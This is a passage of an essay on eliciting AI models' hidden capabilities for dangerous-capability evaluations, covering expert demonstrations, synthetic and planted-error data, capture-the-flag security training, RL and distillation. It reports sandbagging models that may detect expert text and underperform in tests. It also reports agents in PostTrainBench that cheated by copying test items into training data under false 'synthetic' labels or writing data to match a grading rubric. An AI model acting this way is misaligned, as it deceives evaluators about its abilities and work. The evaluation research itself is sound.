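The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes a project that produced something close to the demonstrations an evaluator would want. At least 300 people earned $100 an hour for answering PhD-level questions, and OpenAI used the answers to help its models handle similar ones. One task was to compare ways to study how DNA variants affect gene expression and make a recommendation for a budget under $50,000. Each answer took about two hours, so it cost about $200 before any checking.

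Longer demonstrations are still affordable. At the advertised wet-lab rate, a 40-hour week costs $2,400 to $3,200, so a hundred week-long demonstrations would cost $240,000 to $320,000. A large developer could easily afford that, and so could the attacker Wallace and colleagues imagined, who has at least a million dollars to spend on computing alone. The main difficulty is finding people. Those with the deepest expertise usually have good jobs and don't need the extra income, so the evaluator has to interest them in the work itself.

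Working conditions may also affect quality. 凤凰网 reports on a former journalist, given the pseudonym Katya, who joined several hundred people on a Mercor project. They wrote ideal answers to questions a chatbot user might ask, then listed in detail what made each answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Mercor cancelled the project within days. Nobody told Katya which company would use the data or what for, and a biologist who knew as little would find it hard to judge which details of a procedure to spell out.

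A paid expert can also have a chatbot write the answer. The evaluator would then be distilling the chatbot without knowing it, and the demonstration would be only as good as the chatbot. Nobody seems to have published good figures on how often PhD-level writers do this. When SecureBio asked some of its virologists whether they used language models in their work, they all said no, but that was when o3 was the leading model. Mercor had Katya install monitoring software, which might catch someone pasting in a chatbot's answer but not someone reading it off a phone. Independent reviewers would find the chatbot's errors, but they couldn't tell whether the expert or a chatbot wrote a correct answer.

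### The limits of imitating people

Training a model to imitate experts may not bring out everything it can do, however good the experts are. Similarly, training the password-locked models on Llama 7B's answers often left them far below their hidden ability.

In the Redwood Research post, Clymer describes several ways a model could surpass its human demonstrators. It might be better than people at nearly everything, or at just one part of a task. Clymer's example is a model that recognises who runs an anonymous Twitter account from the writing style, which a human tester in a hurry would probably miss. The model's best strategy may also be one that people would never use. The agents on RE-Bench, for instance, worked through huge branching trees of written reasoning, whereas a person's demonstration would show a single line of thought.

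Models have already overtaken individual experts on several of these tests. On the VCT, o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialities. SecureBio later placed a pre-release model, which scored 52.0%, in the 100th percentile of its human experts. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8% on the questions it didn't refuse. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 48.4% on TroubleshootingBench, or 63.5% after adjusting for refusals, and is considering retiring the test. In 2025, Epoch AI already reported scores of around 85% or more on GPQA Diamond for Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk by a SecureBio researcher, describes many biology tests as essentially saturated.

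Experts still outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on ProtocolQA, a test of fixing serious errors in published protocols. On OpenAI's open-ended version, the model scored 43.5%, while the expert at the 80th percentile of a group of 19 scored 54%.

A model that outperforms most individual experts may still have a lot to learn from what experts write together. Experts wrote the VCT's answer keys, and 42% of Astra's answers were wrong according to those keys. A demonstration that several specialists have debated can be much better than anything one of them would write alone, so the limit on what a model can learn from demonstrations depends on the whole process of writing and checking them. But SecureBio also found a few questions on which models' answers consistently differ from the key. If the models are right about some of those, the experts' answers to them would be bad training data, and models would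 lose marks for correct answers.

Experts can also produce better demonstrations by spending far longer on a task than the model does, so Clymer thinks the problem may become serious only when models are far better than people. Extra time helps most with careful analysis, where it reduces errors, but it helps less when a task needs strategies that would never occur to a person, since an expert may well keep working on the same approach.

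Experts may find it easier to judge a model's attempts than to demonstrate a task themselves. A biologist can often see that an experiment would work even if they would never have thought of it. If experts score the model's attempts, the evaluator can use RL, which lets the model find its own methods. Much of the commercial demand for experts is for this kind of judging. 凤凰网 reports that AI companies have paid billions of dollars for professionals to write grading criteria in fields like finance and advertising, where no program can check whether an answer is good.

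But a rubric gives credit only for what its writer thought of. The rubric for the cervical cancer task lists particular drug targets, so a sound suggestion that the expert had not considered would get no credit. Clymer also warns that if graders can't tell excellent work from work that only looks excellent, training may teach the model to exploit their mistakes. Training on GPT-3.5's ratings had a similar result in the password experiments.

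Experts can also contribute ideas without carrying them out. Clymer suggests that people point a model towards a promising strategy during RL and check that the model really tries it. He proposes this for models that deliberately avoid good strategies, but it could also help an honest model that hasn't found them. Suggesting a strategy is much less work for an expert than giving a full demonstration, although it is still limited to what people can think of.

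Another weakness of human demonstrations is that a model sandbagging on purpose may be able to tell an expert's writing from its own. It could then imitate the expert during training and go back to underperforming in the test, where it sees only its own output. Clymer relays Fabien Roger's suggestion to insert the expert's passages at irregular points in the model's own answers, so that the model can't predict who will write the next word.

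The ceiling matters less when the evaluator wants to know what an attacker could do with the model, because an attacker who hires similar experts and uses SFT will hit the same ceiling. But an attacker who can reliably score the model's attempts can use RL to get past it, so an evaluator who has only tried expert demonstrations may still underestimate that attacker.

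## What can synthetic data and automatically scored tasks supply?

A week-long demonstration from a specialist costs thousands of dollars. A program can produce thousands of training examples overnight, but they are only useful if the evaluator knows the right answers without asking the specialist every time. To get those answers, an evaluator can plant an error and record its location, start from a published solution, or have a program check a model's attempts. The checked attempts can serve as demonstrations for SFT, or their scores can serve as rewards for RL.

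### Planting a known error

A program can turn the correct pond-water protocol into a training example by swapping the calibration and reading steps and recording the change. The faulty protocol becomes the request and the record becomes the answer, which a model can expand into an explanation. Swapping neighbouring steps in a twelve-step protocol gives eleven faulty versions, and removing a step or changing a quantity gives more. OpenAI used protocols with inserted errors in its worst-case training of gpt-oss.

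Some of these changes will be harmless. If the program swaps "label the bottle" and "rinse the beaker", the protocol still works, but the training data teaches the model to call it faulty. And if the original protocol contained a mistake, the answer key omits it, so the model learns to overlook it.

In software, researchers can detect such problems by running the code. *CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) used language models to insert security flaws into copies of real open-source programs. A flaw was kept only if the altered program still passed its own tests and an input triggered the flaw there but not in the original program. Of 16,172 attempts, 1,034 (about 6%) passed. In one part of the project, where a model worked in a single pass, 68% of attempts produced a program that ran and passed its tests, but none of those flaws could be triggered as required. Errors planted in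 laboratory protocols get no comparable check, so a dataset of them could contain many worthless examples without anyone noticing.

Planted errors may also look different from natural ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) notes that inserted code can contain variable names no human would choose, or logic that doesn't fit the rest of the program. A model could learn to spot those signs instead of the error. *BugGen* (2025) describes a similar problem in chip design, where engineers tend to plant bugs in the parts they know best and automated rules produce contrived errors that are easy to detect.

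In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) compared bugs that a coding agent was told to introduce with bugs it introduced by accident while adding a feature. They kept only the cases where existing tests then failed. Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 55% of the deliberate bugs but 41% of the accidental ones. GPT-5 showed a similar gap, although the weaker GPT-4o did slightly better on the accidental bugs. The accidental bugs were also more varied in type, and models trained on them scored about 2 percentage points higher than models trained on roughly twice as many bugs from other datasets. An evaluator could try this in biology by asking a model to adapt a protocol to new equipment and collecting its mistakes, but an expert would have to find them.

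A model trained to correct planted errors can still miss natural ones, even when the two look just alike. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on worked multiplications and 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. They planted errors in a fifth of the examples, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. For example, a worked multiplication of 1,234 by 5,678 might add 9,872 and 86,380 to get 106,252, then correct the total to 96,252. After this training, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of planted errors in Sudoku, but only 8% of the errors made by a version of the same model trained on clean examples. On multiplication, Gemma 3 recognised 83% of planted errors and 20% of natural ones.

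The error generator could exactly reproduce at least 95% of the models' natural errors, so unrealistic errors can't explain the drop in multiplication. Wu and colleagues think that natural errors depend on context in a way that planted ones do not. A model may make errors where it would also judge the wrong step to be correct, whereas the program chose its locations at random. These were very small models checking their own kind of work, so a large model reviewing someone else's protocol may do better. Even so, an evaluator who trains on planted errors should test on natural ones, since a test with planted errors would not have revealed this failure.

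### Rebuilding the steps from a written account

People often publish how they solved a problem but leave out most of the steps they took. Two models can turn such an account into a step-by-step demonstration. Suppose a blog post explains that a household budget's total was wrong because the spreadsheet had stored one column of numbers as text. One model sees only the problem and looks for the fault, perhaps by checking the formula, then the range of cells, then their format. A second model has read the post and plays the spreadsheet, replying to each action as the real one would. The record of their exchange includes some wrong guesses, though these are the first model's rather than the blogger's.

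*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to capture-the-flag competitions, in which players solve security puzzles to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. Organisers often take the puzzles offline afterwards, but players publish their solutions. The researchers collected 6,188 of these write-ups and left out competitions that appeared in their tests. One copy of the model DeepSeek-V3 played the contestant, without seeing the write-up or the flag. Another copy, which had both, simulated the computer and could give a small hint when the contestant was stuck. The researchers kept a run only if the contestant found the flag, the run followed the required format, and another model judged that it agreed with the write-up.

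This produced 9,464 records. Training on them raised Qwen3-32B's average score on three sets of competition challenges from 22.0% to 33.4%. The tests ran on real systems, so enough of the simulated behaviour must have been realistic for the training to help. But the simulated computer may have accepted commands that would fail on a real one, and finding the flag doesn't rule this out. Zhuo and colleagues suspect that unverified records are less useful for learning the reasoning that professional-level challenges require. Their evidence is thin, since the professional set has only 40 challenges and the model's improvement there, from 5.0% to 17.5%, means it solved five more.

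Written sources can also supply short questions and answers. *CyberFactory* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took an answer from a trusted source, such as an authoritative report or the output of a program, and had a model write a question to fit it. Automatic checks then rejected questions that gave the answer away or had more than one correct answer. Starting from a trusted answer prevents the model from inventing facts, but any error in the source still ends up in the training data.

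### Keeping the attempts that pass a check

If a program can check the final answer, nobody has to write the solution. An evaluator could ask a model eight times to multiply 1,234 by 5,678, keep only the attempts that end in 7,006,652, and use those as demonstrations for SFT. This data is on-policy because the model generated it. But the program checks only the final answer, so an attempt with two mistakes that cancel out is also kept.

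In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the Cyber-Zero team replaced simulated systems with real ones. They rebuilt 658 competition challenges and had two models attempt them, which produced 1,006 successful runs. Many were repeated solutions to the easier challenges, so the researchers kept at most two per challenge, leaving 486. Training Qwen3-32B on these raised its score from 22.0% to 31.9% on the same tests, close to the Cyber-Zero result with about a twentieth of the records. Real execution may make each record more valuable, but the difference could also come from the datasets' different challenges.

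| Training data | Model trained | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-Zero: 9,464 simulated records | Qwen3-32B | Three sets of competition challenges | 22.0% | 33.4% |
| CTF-Dojo: 486 verified records | Qwen3-32B | Three sets of competition challenges | 22.0% | 31.9% |
| CyberForge: 880 verified records of the model's own work | Gemma 4 31B | Repairing real security flaws (SEC-bench) | 58.0% | 64.7% |
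| CyberFactory: verified records based on public vulnerability reports | Qwen 3.5 (397B) | Reproducing known flaws (CyberGym) | 29.6% | 58.1% |

Filtering out failed attempts leaves out the hardest problems. The two models solved 274 of the 658 challenges in CTF-Dojo, so the other 384 contributed nothing to the training data. Zhuo and colleagues gave the models write-ups as hints, then deleted the hints from the records. This raised the average number of challenges solved from 168 to 217. Changing incidental details of the systems between attempts also helped, partly because a setup error that blocked one attempt might not affect the next.

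The CyberForge row in the table matters most for elicitation, because Gemma improved by training on its own successful repairs, without a stronger teacher. Lbath and colleagues also examined what the training had changed, using the formula

score = c · q_v + (1 − c) · q_u

where c is the share of tasks on which the model edits the program and then tests its edit, q_v is its success rate on those tasks, and q_u is its success rate on the rest. In the 12B version of Gemma, training raised c from 21% to 83% while q_v hardly moved. The smaller model had learned to check its work, which fixes the kind of failure METR calls spurious. In the 31B version, trained on records from GPT-5.4-mini, c was already 93%, and most of the gain came from a 10-point rise in q_v. Similar training data can therefore fix a bad habit in one model and improve the quality of another's work.

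Too little data can make a model worse. The 12B model solved 8.7% of the SEC-bench tasks before training, 3.6% after training on 220 records, and 16.0% after 880. Similarly, on the easiest of three test sets, a Qwen3-14B model scored 60% before training, slightly less after training on a tenth of the Cyber-Zero challenges, and 74% after training on the full dataset. The password-locked models often needed only one demonstration. The 12B and Qwen3-14B models probably needed more because they had to learn part of the task. An evaluator who sees no improvement after training on only a few hundred synthetic records shouldn't conclude that the model has reached its limit.

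Narrow training can also damage abilities outside its subject. A 7B model that other researchers had trained to repair ordinary software scored zero on all three sets of security challenges. Zhuo and colleagues found that it often failed to follow basic instructions. After Cyber-Zero training it averaged 16.7%, so its earlier zero was a poor measure of its potential.

### Replacing demonstrations with a scorer

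Programs can supply both the problems and the scores for RL. For example, one program can make a 4×4 Sudoku puzzle by filling a grid correctly and blanking out some squares. The model tries to complete it, and a second program gives one point if every row, column and block contains the numbers 1 to 4 and the given numbers haven't changed.

One common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same puzzle several times and compares each score with the rest of the group. The advantage of attempt i is

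A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / sd(r)

where r_i is its score. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the puzzle. A useful generator therefore has to keep the problems within the model's reach, perhaps by blanking out more squares as the model improves.

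*Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács, 2025) applies this approach to cryptography puzzles. A program generated and scored the puzzles, and Llama-3.1-8B learned to solve them using Python. The model improved on new puzzles of the same type and on two outside tests, one of which included challenges unrelated to cryptography. The researchers attribute the gains to better use of tools and more methodical reasoning. That would explain why the gains carried over to the outside tests, but it also means that higher scores on those tests are weak evidence of new knowledge of cryptography.

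A model can also learn to generate the problems. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), one agent plants bugs in software and another repairs them. The first agent receives the highest reward when a small but nonzero fraction of repairs succeed. Failed repairs also become new problems, which makes the collection more like the mistakes programmers make.

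Generating scored tasks in bulk takes little compute. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) compares several generation methods, each of which needed about 200 candidates and 2.3 to 2.9 million tokens of model output to get 100 tasks that passed verification. Demonstrations can still be a useful starting point. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) describes a 4B model that trained on 2,000 demonstrations before RL. The best demonstrations contained long written reasoning and came from a model working without guidance. Before RL, the 4B model succeeded in 73% of 500 test runs.

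### Why laboratory work is harder to score

A program can instantly compare a flag submitted in a hacking challenge with the correct one, or run a repaired piece of software to check whether the flaw is gone. To check an experimental plan properly, someone may have to carry out the experiment, which can take days and can fail for reasons unrelated to the plan. Programs can still check some parts of laboratory work, such as how much water to add to dilute a solution. But they can't test whether a technician would recognise a spoiled culture, so evaluators usually use a model to grade answers against a rubric.

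Such a grader can reward the wrong thing. If it gave a point to every answer about the pond-water protocol that mentions calibration, RL would teach the model to mention calibration in every answer, including answers about a contaminated sample. If a model from the same family as the grader wrote the problems and the rubric, both may have the same misconceptions, and the grader would then accept wrong answers that match the rubric.

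Experts could review a sample of the generated examples to estimate how many are wrong, which the generator and grader can't do. But checking each example may take half as long as writing it, as it did for GPQA, and a sample may miss rare errors.

Synthetic data has other advantages that may justify some loss of realism. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of security agents, concludes that synthetic and partly synthetic data is less realistic than real data but safer and easier to control and repeat. For example, researchers who plant a flaw in their own copy of a program don't expose anyone who uses the original, although a model trained on such flaws may still become more capable of causing harm.

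### Agents that find their own training data

An evaluator can also have an AI agent both gather the training data and fine-tune the model. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a small base model, a test on which to improve its score, and ten hours with one graphics processor. A base model has had its initial training but hasn't yet learned to follow instructions reliably. The agents could search the web and had to find or make all the training data themselves. Each agent worked with four base models and seven tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, coding, science and health advice.

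Models trained by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored a weighted average of 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the versions that their developers had trained to follow instructions. But the untrained models reached 18.1% when the prompt contained a few worked examples, so much of the agents' apparent success came from teaching the models to answer in the right format. On GPQA, most of the models the agents trained did worse than random guessing.

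Agents did much better when the task was narrow and easy to check. One of them trained Gemma 3 4B to 89% on a test of writing correct commands for software tools, while Google's own version scored 67%. This gap suggests that a general-purpose model can score well below what cheap, targeted training would achieve, which is the problem of under-elicitation. It doesn't show that the agent is a better trainer in general, because Google had trained its version for many purposes.

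Almost all the agents relied on SFT and focused on the data and the training settings. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 collected 203,178 coding examples and filtered out any that contained function names from the test, but ran out of time to train on the rest. It cut the set to 20,000 examples and scored 29%, then used up to 30,000 and scored 37%. Only Claude-based agents tried RL, always after SFT and mostly on tasks with checkable answers.

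Newer agents have closed much of the gap. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports November results for Qwen3-4B, one of the four base models. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.5%, compared with 44.8% for the official version. Performance was still uneven. An agent running Kimi K3 beat the official version on health advice but scored zero on the software-tools test.

Test items often ended up in the training data, although the rules forbade it. Rank and colleagues found 23 cases of cheating among the agents they audited, and nearly all involved contamination. Opus 4.6, the best performer, accounted for 12 of the 23 cases, in 84 runs. Some agents loaded the test directly, and one repeated all 448 GPQA questions ten times so that the model would memorise them. Others copied test questions into scripts and labelled them as synthetic examples. Opus 4.6 also used a public dataset that already contained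 problems derived from the coding test. This is harder to detect because the agent never has to open the test itself.

Kimi K2.5 read the grading criteria for the health test and wrote training data to match them. Training on this data might teach a model to include whatever earns points without improving its advice. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a later system, ANDES, which uses diagnostic reports on a model's weaknesses to decide what data to generate next. This kind of tailoring is legitimate if the reports come from separate practice problems, but if they come from the test, the final score no longer shows how the model would do on new problems. An evaluator who delegates data collection to an agent should therefore prevent it from accessing the test items and their rubrics, and search any public datasets it downloads for copies of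 them.

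## What happens when another model writes the demonstrations?

Many of the demonstrations in the last section came from a model other than the student. In Cyber-Zero, for example, DeepSeek-V3 played the contestant and Qwen3-32B learned from the records. A teacher model is cheap to run and can work without breaks, but it makes the result harder to interpret. If the student's score rises, some of the new ability may have come from the teacher. How much depends largely on whether the teacher is weaker than the student, stronger, or the same model.

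### An earlier model as the teacher

A developer testing a new model usually still has the old one, perhaps in a helpful-only version, and can use it to write the demonstrations. According to Greenblatt and colleagues, Anthropic did this in 2024, when it fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude to elicit Claude 3's cyber capabilities and its knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

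Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* doesn't mention those demonstrations in its account of the tests, but it does say that the tests may not have drawn out the model's full abilities. Anthropic tested a version of Claude 3 Opus, the largest model in the family, that refused less often than the public one. One warning sign would have been a 25% improvement over the older Claude 2.1 on either of two sets of biology questions, but Opus stayed below that threshold. It beat Claude 2.1 on a new multiple-choice test but did worse on experimental tests of biological design and on two of four general medical and biology tests. In the cyber tests, Opus made no meaningful progress without hints. With detailed hints, it often wrote a program that needed only a few corrections to work, and Anthropic thought that better prompting and fine-tuning might fix some of the failures.

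It is odd for a larger, newer model to score below its predecessor. Training it to answer like the predecessor could cause this, and would also have made a 25% improvement over Claude 2.1 less likely. But this is only one possible explanation, because the model card doesn't connect the low scores to the demonstrations, and the design tests were new and experimental. Anthropic had also set its thresholds with some margin for imperfect elicitation.

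Greenblatt and colleagues object that such demonstrations may leave ability hidden, as Llama 7B's answers did in their experiment. An earlier Claude was probably much closer in ability to Claude 3 than Llama 7B was to GPT-4, so less ability may have stayed hidden. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much less, because nobody knows what Claude 3 could have done with better demonstrations.

### The model as its own teacher

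A model that learns only from its own best answers can't inherit another model's mistakes or knowledge. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) measured how much this kind of training helps a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math. They sampled 256 of the model's answers to each of 7,500 problems, then trained it on up to eight correct answers per problem. Its accuracy rose from 64.0% to 74.7% on the training problems but only from 62.6% to 63.4% on new ones, so the model had mostly memorised its own solutions.

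They then tried correct answers from a version of the same model that had gone through RL on mathematics problems. This time the student reached 74.2% on new problems, almost level with its teacher's 74.8%. The teacher's solutions must have been better, but Kim and colleagues couldn't identify how. The solutions weren't longer than the original model's, and they contained fewer phrases like "wait" and "let's verify", which people often take as signs of careful reasoning.

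An improvement from self-training is good evidence of what the student can do, since it had no other source of answers, but a small improvement is only weak evidence that the student has reached its limit. An evaluator who stopped at 63.4% would have missed about 11 points that RL could bring out.

### What a stronger teacher supplies

Suppose a stronger model reviews the pond-water protocol. Its answer might include advice to calibrate the meter with solutions of known acidity on either side of the expected reading. It might also go through the steps in order, checking what each depends on, and put the most serious fault first. A student model trained on such answers could learn the fact about calibration, the method of checking, or just the habit of putting the most serious fault first.

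If the student could already identify the fault but used to bury it in a list, the new habit raises its score and makes the test more accurate. If it couldn't calibrate a meter before, its score also rises, but the training has added to the ability that the evaluator was trying to measure.

Style is the easiest thing to copy from another model's demonstrations. In 2023, many developers thought they could match ChatGPT cheaply by training open models on its answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this with models of up to 13 billion parameters and a broad collection of ChatGPT conversations. Paid raters judged about 70% of the best model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and general problem solving, the models did no better than before the training, and sometimes worse.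 They had learned to write confident, well-organised answers that were often wrong, and raters without specialist knowledge didn't notice. An evaluator who relies on non-expert graders could also mistake better style for greater capability.

Narrow imitation worked much better than broad imitation. When Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 factual questions and answers in the style of one particular test, student models trained on them came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that test. Six thousand questions can't have covered most of the facts in the test, so the training probably brought out knowledge the student models already had. Elicitation fine-tuning is also narrow, so this result is a better guide to what it can achieve than the failure of broad imitation.

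Two years later, broad imitation of reasoning succeeded too. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, first trained a model with RL and no worked solutions. This raised its score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong school mathematicians, from 15.6% to 77.9% (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). DeepSeek then built the R1 model and used it to teach several smaller models, which beat the versions that their original developers had trained to follow instructions. In the later journal version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning can be "transferred" to smaller models. Their wording leaves open whether the smaller models gained an ability or already had it.

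### Can distillation extend a model's range?

One way to find out is to give the original model many more attempts. Researchers call the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts pass@k. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Training can raise a model's average score while narrowing the range of problems it can solve when given many attempts. Suppose a model solves an easy problem 50% of the time and a hard one 1% of the time, and training changes these figures to 90% and 0.1%. Its average score rises from about 26% to 45%, but its chance of solving the hard problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from 92% to 23%.

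In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with RL did better than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. This held across mathematics, coding and problems with images. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest questions it could solve in a set of school mathematics problems, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

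By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that RL mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, whereas a stronger teacher can give it new ways of reasoning.

Kim and colleagues agree that distillation can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but attribute this to new knowledge. They trained a student on data meant to teach it a way of reasoning and little else. A stronger model, QwQ-32B, wrote the solutions, and only for problems the student had already solved at least once in 256 attempts. Training on these raised the student's score on a standard mathematics test from 60% to 68%, but the original model matched it when given enough attempts. They compared this with a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained on about 800,000 of R1's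 answers. DeepSeek's model solved 70.0% of the AIME 2025 problems within 256 attempts, while the base model solved 56.7% and did no better with 512.

That gap is only four problems, 21 against 17, but the results on the larger mathematics test followed the same pattern. The experiment can't show that new knowledge alone made the difference. Kim and colleagues' student was trained on at most 30,000 solutions, while DeepSeek's had at least 25 times as much data, some of which probably covered harder problems.

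Other results complicate both accounts. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that a small number of teacher examples can beat RL on the same base model, and that the examples mainly made the student more likely to try several approaches and monitor its own reasoning. A small dataset can't contain much new knowledge, so the examples probably elicited habits the student could already produce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RL can also take a model beyond its original range if researchers choose problems based on what the model can already solve. All these experiments used fairly small models and mostly tested mathematics, so it is unclear how far the results apply to a frontier model answering questions about laboratory work.

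Evaluators can still use Kim and colleagues' filter, which leaves out any problem the student fails 256 times in a row. The student's true success rate on such a problem is almost certainly below about 1.2%. The filter lets an evaluator use a stronger teacher with less risk of adding knowledge. Some risk remains, because the teacher's solution to a problem the student can already solve may contain a trick the student doesn't know. The filter also requires an easy way to check thousands of answers, and it removes the hardest problems, which may matter most for a dangerous capability.

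### Dividing the gain between teacher and student

In the password-lock experiments, performance gap recovered (PGR) compared a trained model with its own hidden ability. In distillation, the evaluator compares it with the teacher:

PGR = (trained student − untrained student) / (teacher − untrained student)

A PGR of 100% therefore means only that the student has matched its teacher. It may be able to do better still.

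Suppose an untrained student scores 20% on a test and its teacher scores 60%. The evaluator trains one copy of the student on the teacher's answers to a set of practice prompts, and a second copy on its own answers to the same prompts after a filter has removed the wrong ones.

| Model | Score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | 20% | 0% |
| Student trained on its own filtered answers | 28% | 20% |
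| Student trained on the teacher's answers | 40% | 50% |
| Teacher | 60% | 100% |

Training on the teacher's answers raised the student's score from 20% to 40%. The student could reach 28% without a teacher, so by this comparison the other 12 points came from the teacher. If the evaluator reported only the 40%, readers might assume that the student had always been capable of it. With both figures, they know that the student could score at least 28% without the teacher.

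The 12 points may not represent new ability, though. The filter removes every prompt the student never answered correctly, but the teacher probably answered many of those. The second copy may therefore have done worse because it trained on fewer and easier problems. The evaluator can check this by training another copy on the teacher's answers to only the prompts the filter kept.

Even with the same prompts, training a student on its own answers may be a poor way to bring out its ability, so comparing the result with training on a teacher's answers can overstate the teacher's contribution. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the teacher was the student itself after RL that provided problems and scores but no solutions. The student closed 95% of the gap to this teacher when it trained on the teacher's answers, and only 7% when it trained on its own. The comparison would credit the teacher with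 almost all of the gain, but the student could have gained nearly all of those points without any outside teacher.

An RL run on the same prompts would therefore be a useful addition. If RL raised the invented student's score to 38%, the evaluator would have good reason to think the teacher had mostly elicited existing ability. If RL left it at 28%, the evaluator still couldn't tell, because RL also fails when a model has the ability but never happens to use it during training.

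The 20-point gap between the trained student and its teacher is just as hard to interpret. The student may be too small to match the teacher, or it may have needed more examples or ones closer to how it already solves problems.

PGR also becomes meaningless if the teacher is weaker than the student. If the teacher is an earlier model that scores 15%, a student that improves from 20% to 25% has a PGR of −100%. For a case like Claude 3, the evaluator would have to report the raw scores instead.

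### When the student can't follow its teacher

A better teacher doesn't always produce a better student. Suppose a strong model writes out the multiplication of 1,234 by 5,678 in a thousand different ways, all without error. A student trained on these examples only learns to continue from correct working. In the test it has to continue from its own working, which may contain errors it never saw in training. This is more likely in longer tasks. The teacher may also skip steps that the student needs, or use methods that the student can't carry out reliably.

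This is the problem with off-policy data, and it may be one reason why OpenAI had no success with SFT on a stronger model's solutions in its worst-case test of gpt-oss. An evaluator can estimate the mismatch before training by calculating the student's perplexity on the teacher's answers:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}) )

Here x is the prompt, y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the answer, and p is the probability the student gives to each token. A perplexity of 2 means the student was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Yue and colleagues used this measure on two competition problems and found that a base model gave low perplexity to the answers of its RL-trained version, so the base model could easily have written them itself. High perplexity is harder to interpret, because the teacher's style may be unfamiliar to the student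 or its answers may draw on knowledge the student lacks.

On-policy distillation avoids the mismatch by having the student write the text. The teacher reads the student's attempt and, at each token, calculates its own probabilities for what should come next. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used a common version of this method, which reduces the following quantity at every position:

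D(p_S ‖ p_T) = Σ_v p_S(v) · log( p_S(v) / p_T(v) )

The sum runs over every next token v, and p_S and p_T are the student's and teacher's probabilities for it. If the student gives "calibrate" and "label" 50% each and the teacher gives them 90% and 10%, the value is 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. The value is zero when the two models' probabilities are the same.

The student gets feedback on every token, including those that follow its own mistakes, whereas in RL it would usually get one score for the whole attempt. But the method requires the teacher's probabilities, which companies often don't give to customers who use a model over the internet. It also works best if the two models divide text into the same tokens. Tang and colleagues had to restrict the calculation to shared tokens when the models came from different families. A developer with its own stronger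 model can meet these conditions more easily than an outside evaluator.

On-policy distillation doesn't help to separate the student's ability from the teacher's, because the student can learn new facts and methods from the teacher's probabilities even though it writes all the text.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated in 2025, shows that reading the training data isn't enough to check what a teacher has passed on. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a teacher a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats, and collect its answers to unrelated requests. They fine-tune a student on those answers and then ask the student about cats. In the example in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the teacher only continues lists of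 numbers such as "845, 778, 982", but the student sometimes comes to love cats anyway.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student shared a base model. Tang and colleagues have since found it between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs, though it was usually much weaker. They compared each student with control students whose teachers had no favourite animal. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and saw their training data in a different order, 19% of students exceeded every control, by a median of less than one percentage point. On-policy distillation also passed on the preference, even though the student wrote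 all the text.

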